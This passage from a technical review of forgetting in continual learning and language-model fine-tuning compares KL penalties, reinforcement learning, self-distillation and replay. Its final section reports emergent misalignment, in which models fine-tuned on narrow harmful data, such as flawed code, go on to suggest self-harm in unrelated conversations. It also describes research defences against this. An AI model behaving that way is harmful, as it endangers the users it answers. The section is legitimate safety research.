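Compact memory is twice as accurate as replay at the smallest memory size, and comes within four points of joint training with a memory of 2% of the data. It also beats a K-prior with randomly chosen examples, so the improvement comes from the vectors as well as from matching predictions. In theory, 768 vectors would be enough for linear regression, but 0.3% of ImageNet is about 3,800 vectors and 2% is about 25,600. The logistic problem is harder to summarise because its curvature changes and it has a thousand classes.

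A smaller experiment comes closer to the theory. The researchers divided the USPS digits into five tasks of 1,000 images each. In every task, the model classified digits as odd or even, using the pixels as features. Accuracy rose from 84.0% with ten vectors per task to 91.8% with 50, but only to 92.9% with 200. Fifty vectors per task make 250 in all, close to the model's 257 features.

On Permuted MNIST, compact memory's advantage over replay was smaller and disappeared as the memory grew. With features from a CLIP vision transformer, compact memory scored 52.2% and replay 49.0% when each stored 1% of the data. At 10%, compact memory scored 61.3% and replay 62.3%. All these scores are low because a network pretrained on natural images extracts little from shuffled pixels.

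### Why deep networks remain harder to summarise

Compact memory is limited to the last layer because the gradient calculation relies on fixed features. If the layers below also learn, the features of every old image change. Stored images can be run through the updated network to get their new features, but memory vectors can't be updated this way because they are points in the old feature space with no corresponding images.

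One could try using the Jacobian of the whole network in place of the features, but each memory vector would then need one number per weight. For a ResNet-18, that is about 11 million numbers, which take up the space of roughly 3,600 CIFAR images. The vectors would also describe the Jacobians only as they were at the end of one task, so even perfect vectors would leave the error that Khan and Swaroop's analysis attributes to changing Jacobians.

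Keeping more terms of the approximation is no easier. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) replaces a penalty on the old data with a Taylor polynomial around the old weights, which the learner can store. Its memory use grows exponentially with the order of the polynomial, so only low orders are practical. A network with a million weights has about a trillion second-order coefficients, ignoring symmetry, and a million times as many third-order ones. LAFTR avoids this growth by following the products of weights through the layers without writing out their coefficients.

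*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) keeps separate sums for each layer. It deals with models that combine the weight changes from several separately trained tasks. To stop one task's changes from disturbing another's internal representations, the method stores two small matrices per layer, whose Kronecker product approximates the layer's part of the Gauss-Newton matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have about two million entries, compared with a trillion in the part they approximate. The approximation leaves out interactions between layers, which LAFTR was designed to capture.

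*SPACE-LoRA* (2026) applies the running sum from linear regression inside a deep network. At the end of each task, it sums $xx^\top$ over the activations $x$ entering each module and adds the result to the total from earlier tasks. The leading eigenvectors of this total are the directions in which past activations were largest overall, and the method protects some of them during later training. It needs no old examples, and its storage does not grow with the number of tasks. But each task's sum is computed from the activations at the end of that task, so it becomes outdated if later training changes what enters the module.

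*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives exact formulas in terms of weights for frozen features, small trainable additions to a frozen model, and networks that behave as if they were linear in their weights. It also gives an exact result in terms of outputs that holds for any architecture or training method. If the old network fitted its task perfectly, the increase in squared-error loss is half the average squared change in outputs on the old data. Calculating this increase takes only two passes over the old data, one with the old network and one with the new, but the learner must have kept that data.

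## Language models: preserving behaviour when the old training data is missing

The summaries in the previous section require processing the old data before discarding it, but most people who adapt a language model never had that data. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on the text so far. Its developer first trains it on a vast collection of documents (pretraining), then trains it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests (post-training). Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower dataset, often by someone who has only the finished weights. Developers rarely publish the pretraining data, and few people could afford to process it again. The data also isn't divided into tasks, so nobody has a complete list of old skills to check.

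### What fine-tuning removes

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four models on documents containing new facts. One collection had 5,000 synthetic news articles about changes in the world. The table gives scores (%) for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights.

| Test | After pretraining | After post-training | After fine-tuning on the news |
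|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the news | – | 15.5 | 40.9 |
| Following instructions | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Mathematics | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| General reasoning (BBH) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |

The largest losses were in the three skills that post-training had improved most. Across all the tests of old skills, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was 0.83 for this model, above 0.9 for two others and 0.56 for the fourth. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the post-trained score, so random error in that score inflates the correlation, but it cannot explain a 25-point fall in mathematics. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained state. A penalty meant to preserve old behaviour therefore has to cover conversations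 and worked problems as well as ordinary documents.

### The KL penalty and its prompts

The usual output penalty for a language model compares its next-token probabilities with those of the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_w$ the current one, training minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(w)+\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

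Here $x$ is a prompt together with any tokens already written after it, $P$ is the distribution of such texts, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some methods reverse the order of the two models in the divergence. The penalty is functional regularisation with texts from $P$ in place of the old data. Among its forerunners, Learning without Forgetting took its inputs from the new task, and pseudorehearsal generated artificial ones.

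The choice of $P$ can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the only tokens are "yes" and "no", and there are two prompts, one from the new task and one from the old data. The original model gives "yes" a probability of 50% on the new prompt and 90% on the old one. Fine-tuning could produce either of these versions:

| Version | "Yes" on the new prompt | Divergence there | "Yes" on the old prompt | Divergence there |
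|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.51 | 90% | 0 |
| Second | 70% | 0.09 | 10% | 1.76 |

If $P$ contains only the new prompt, the penalty is almost six times as large for the first version, which has forgotten nothing, as for the second, which has reversed its old answer. If both prompts are equally common, the average divergence is 0.26 for the first version and 0.92 for the second. The first version has the smaller penalty once the old prompt makes up more than about 19% of $P$.

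In a real network both answers depend on the same weights, so when one answer changes, the other usually changes somewhat too. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether this link is strong enough to make old prompts unnecessary.

### Reinforcement learning on new-task prompts

Anyone who fine-tunes a model has the prompts for the new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source, such as a person or a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. Training on answers the current model has just generated is called on-policy. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

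*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on three tasks: following instructions, answering exam questions (MMLU), and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The researchers trained a model on one task, then tested it on the other two tasks as well as a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. For supervised fine-tuning, they used only correct answers from a model with 70 billion weights. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on the other tests, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

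| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

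In three of the six cases, GRPO learned more than supervised fine-tuning and still forgot far less, so its low forgetting does not come simply from learning less.

The version of GRPO in the table includes a KL penalty on the new-task prompts. Chen and colleagues removed it and found about the same balance of gains and losses, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They attribute GRPO's advantage to on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, but it caused a great deal when all the answers came from the original model.

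*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows how supervised training on new data alone can erase old behaviour. It represents a model as a mixture, with weight $\beta$ on the old behaviour and $1-\beta$ on the new. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Supervised training minimises the divergence from the new behaviour to the mixture, which increases with $\beta$ and is zero only at $\beta=0$. The optimal mixture therefore keeps none of the old behaviour. However, the mixture uses a single $\beta$ for all prompts, whereas a language model can change its answers to new prompts and leave its other answers largely alone. The theorem shows that this training pushes towards forgetting, but how strongly it does so in a real model depends on how closely the model's answers to different prompts are linked.

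### Divergence on the new task as a predictor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that how much a fine-tuned model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured only on new-task prompts. If this held in all cases, one could monitor forgetting without any old data.

They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, and used GRPO without a KL penalty. They measured the language models' old abilities with six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. As accuracy on the new task rose, models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much of their old ability, while those trained with reinforcement learning lost almost none. A quadratic function of the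 new-task divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

The relation was stronger in a small experiment. A network first learned from pictures of digits and clothing, then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different sets of outputs were equally accurate. The divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The sum of the absolute weight changes explained 34%, and weighting the changes by Fisher information from the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does, raised this to 58%. The comparison did not include the most direct alternative, the change in outputs on the clothing pictures.

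Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea by changing the training labels. For each digit, they calculated the distribution of correct labels closest to the original network's outputs, then trained a network on labels from that distribution with supervised learning. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the choice of labels affected forgetting more than the algorithm did, at least in this experiment.

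A short calculation shows why on-policy training tends to stay close to the original model. Let $p$ be the original distribution over answers to one prompt, and $S$ the set of correct answers. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\bigr)-\log p(S).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q=p(\cdot\mid S)$. Sampling answers from the original model and keeping only the correct ones gives this distribution. Suppose the model gives two correct answers probabilities of 40% and 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 50%. Keeping only the correct answers raises their probabilities to 80% and 20%, with a divergence of 0.69. Training on supervised examples that always use the second answer would also lead to perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 2.30.

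Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the perfect solution closest to the original model, but the proof requires conditions that neural networks do not generally satisfy. The proof also measures closeness by the divergence from the new model to the original, while the divergence in the other direction was the best predictor of forgetting. This difference in direction seems minor, since the divergence used in the proof still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment.

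### Where the prediction fails

Chen and colleagues calculated the same divergence for their smaller models and found that its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Most of the correlation came from the difference between GRPO, which had low divergence and little forgetting, and supervised training, which had more of both.

Their figures also let us compare supervised training on the original model's own correct answers with supervised training on the larger model's. In four of six cases, the version with the larger divergence forgot less. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned exam questions from its own answers, the divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points on other tests. With the larger model's answers, the divergence was 9.2 and it lost 11.9 points. GRPO on Countdown gave the same model a divergence of 34.9 but a loss of less than one point.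 No single divergence threshold would have separated safe runs from harmful ones across these tasks.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found even less agreement when models learned from documents. For two models and two collections of documents, they compared the divergence on the new documents with losses in mathematics and instruction following. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, with five positive and three negative. Each comes from only a few fine-tuned models, so the individual values mean little, but together they do not support a general law linking the divergence to the losses.

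Adding a KL penalty on the new documents also gave mixed results. When Qwen 2.5 3B learned the news articles, the penalty raised its final mathematics score from 23.9% to 36.2%, close to the original 37.2%, but lowered its news score from 44.6% to 37.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty lowered the instruction-following score from 68.1% to 64.9%, further below the original model's 85.3%.

The kernel formula may explain the conflicting results. When the model is trained on the same answers, a longer run or a higher learning rate tends to increase the changes on both new and old prompts, so one predicts the other. Training on different answers can move the weights in different directions, so equal changes on the new prompts may come with very different changes elsewhere.

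### Measuring the divergence on old prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the penalty in GRPO uses the wrong prompts. They prove a bound on the change in the average reward for an old task:

$$|\text{change in reward}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

$B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on old prompts, each followed by text from the old model. With rewards of 0 or 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 guarantees that accuracy changes by at most ten percentage points. At a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. For long answers, the bound is therefore useful only if the model has hardly changed. Measuring the divergence on new prompts doesn't give this guarantee unless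 they are similar enough to the old ones.

Luo and colleagues trained models that handle images as well as text on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets, which were less likely to have been in the original models' pretraining data. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B. GSPO is another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

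| Method | Just after learning each task (%) | After all five tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO, penalty on current prompts | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning again forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but it still lost 11 to 14 points without a penalty. For this model, the penalty on current prompts raised GRPO's final accuracy by almost four points. Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain across their three model sizes, and the penalty always reduced learning of the new tasks.

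CPO stores no old prompts either. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them, much as Synaptic Intelligence protects the weights that contributed most to earlier learning. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. The researchers still needed old prompts to measure how far the model had diverged from its earlier versions, and they found much less drift with CPO than with GSPO.

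The new-task divergence is still useful for comparing training runs that start from the same model and learn the same task. It is easy to measure, and a large value may be an early sign of forgetting. Even when the divergence is small, checking whether a particular old skill has survived requires old prompts. Perhaps not many are needed, since Benjamin and colleagues used only a few hundred examples to estimate an average change in a network's outputs.

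### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many tasks have only examples of good answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on-policy from such examples by using one model in two roles. The teacher receives the prompt and a worked example, while the student receives only the prompt. The student generates an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every step of that answer. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

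This works because a language model can use an example in its prompt without changing its weights. On a test of tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them with a suitable one. The prompted model, which serves as the teacher, also stayed relatively close to the original, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples.

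The researchers tested the method on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. Models learned each skill better with it than with supervised fine-tuning, without a significant loss on the six benchmarks from *RL's Razor*. A single model could also learn all three skills in sequence and keep the earlier ones, whereas a model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost each skill once training on the next began. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters from 2025. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly and 98% of indirect questions, compared with 80% of each for supervised fine-tuning.

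Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also did worse than supervised fine-tuning when both were applied to a 3B model, which was less able to use the examples. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

SDPO, a related method whose teacher receives feedback on the student's answers, did much worse over a longer sequence of tasks. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With a fixed teacher, SDPO at first learned faster than GRPO, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics against GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was only 9.9%. A version whose teacher followed the student more closely collapsed after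 the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

Wang and colleagues think that errors and habits of style pass from teacher to student and back again because the method trains on every token. They also found the largest losses on tasks at an intermediate distance from the training data. These tasks may be similar enough for the training to affect them, but too different to benefit. An average over new-task prompts would not show which old tasks lose the most.

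*OPDArena* (2026) separates the effect of the teacher from that of on-policy data. Students that trained on their own answers kept most of their other abilities when the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, but generally lost more when it was trained with supervised fine-tuning. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the kind of mathematics used in training, but on other tests they scored 8.6 points below the original model on average, while the teachers scored 11.4 points below it. The students may have inherited some of their loss from the teachers, so the result does not show how much forgetting the distillation itself caused.

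### Text the model writes itself

A language model can also generate text to replace its old training data. Unlike the random inputs used in pseudorehearsal, this text resembles the data the model learned from. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) generate such text with the original model before fine-tuning, then apply the KL penalty to it.

If $p_0(x)$ and $p_w(x)$ are the probabilities that the original and current models give to a whole text $x$, then

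$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_w)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_0}\bigl[\log p_0(x)-\log p_w(x)\bigr].$$

Only the second term depends on the current weights, so ordinary next-token training on the generated text minimises this divergence on average. Comparing the two models' full next-token probabilities at each step has the same aim but gives less noisy gradients, because it uses the original model's probability for every possible token instead of only the token it generated.

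In one experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting of the methods they compared, whether it used real pretraining text or generated text. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, learned less and forgot more.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To replace the missing training data, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a document, and it generated text resembling research abstracts, stories and computer code. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated the drop in performance on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

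Those benchmarks may miss the skills learned in post-training, which declined most in Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments. Text generated from an opening marker looks like pretraining documents, so it may contain few conversations in which a model follows instructions or refuses requests. The sample can also miss rare subjects, just as a randomly chosen memory can miss small groups.

Marek and colleagues also found that better inputs cannot remove the trade-off between keeping one language and learning another when a model has little spare capacity. They compared two English-language models with six million weights each. The one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. The other, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, had little spare capacity and could improve in Spanish only by losing some English. A stronger penalty preserved more of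 its English but made it learn less Spanish.

### A small share of pretraining text

If some of the old text is available, one can mix it into the fine-tuning data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that a share of only 1% greatly reduces forgetting, measured by the loss on pretraining text. When a small model was fine-tuned on scientific papers, drawing that 1% from a larger pool of distinct pretraining text reduced forgetting further, but a small pool was enough for the method to work well. The paper attributes this partly to the diversity of the pretraining data.

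*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replay significantly reduced forgetting of general web text. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), replay can also improve learning of the new task, making the new data up to 2.06 times as effective. The same paper found that models performed better when pretraining included the specialist data, however much replay was used later.

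These results are encouraging for subset-based methods, but the loss on pretraining text is an average, so it would barely rise if the model lost a rare skill. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites evidence that average accuracy can stay stable while performance on individual examples drops sharply.

People without the original training text can try a public collection instead, but the result depends on how they train on it. In the Verilog experiment, Marek and colleagues replaced Llama's unpublished data with training data from OLMo 3, an open model. The KL penalty worked as well on this text as on generated text, but ordinary next-token training on it increased forgetting. Their explanation is that next-token training made the model learn a new collection of text, while the KL penalty only required its predictions on that text to stay the same.

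### Preserving safety training

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. One partial explanation is that the model forgets its earlier safety training.

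Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on four harmful datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security, and calculated the penalty only on the fine-tuning data. They then asked the models general questions from outside that data. They also checked whether each model had learned the narrow harmful behaviour, could still learn harmless tasks, and still gave coherent answers.

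The penalty was quite effective at preventing harmful answers to the general questions, and the answers stayed coherent. An output penalty on new-task data can therefore protect behaviour on other prompts. However, the penalty also largely prevented the models from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, and they did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. So much of the protection may have come from limiting new learning, as with the restrained network in the first section. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that broad misalignment can appear after a little further training without the penalty.

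The best results came from mixing examples of good behaviour into the fine-tuning data. Random examples only partly prevented the misalignment and made answers less coherent. The researchers therefore ranked the examples with the help of several models that they had deliberately misaligned on other harmful datasets. For an example $d$, the score was

$$s_d=\frac{\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{mis}}(d)-\mathcal L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{\mathcal L_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon},$$

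where $\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of the misaligned models, $\mathcal L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the loss of the original model, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means that misalignment makes the good answer much less likely. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which led to incoherent answers elsewhere, so the researchers removed them. The remaining selection prevented broad misalignment and still allowed the models to learn both the harmless tasks and the narrow behaviour.

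The choice was easier here than for most memories because the researchers could misalign models on purpose and measure which answers changed. This approach would be harder to use for a loss that nobody had anticipated.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested older continual-learning methods, including Learning without Forgetting, elastic weight consolidation and Dark Experience Replay, on the same kind of problem. The tests used three language models and three tasks: school mathematics, judging the sentiment of a sentence, and programming. Dark Experience Replay gave the best balance between safety and learning, even when a large share of the fine-tuning data was harmful.
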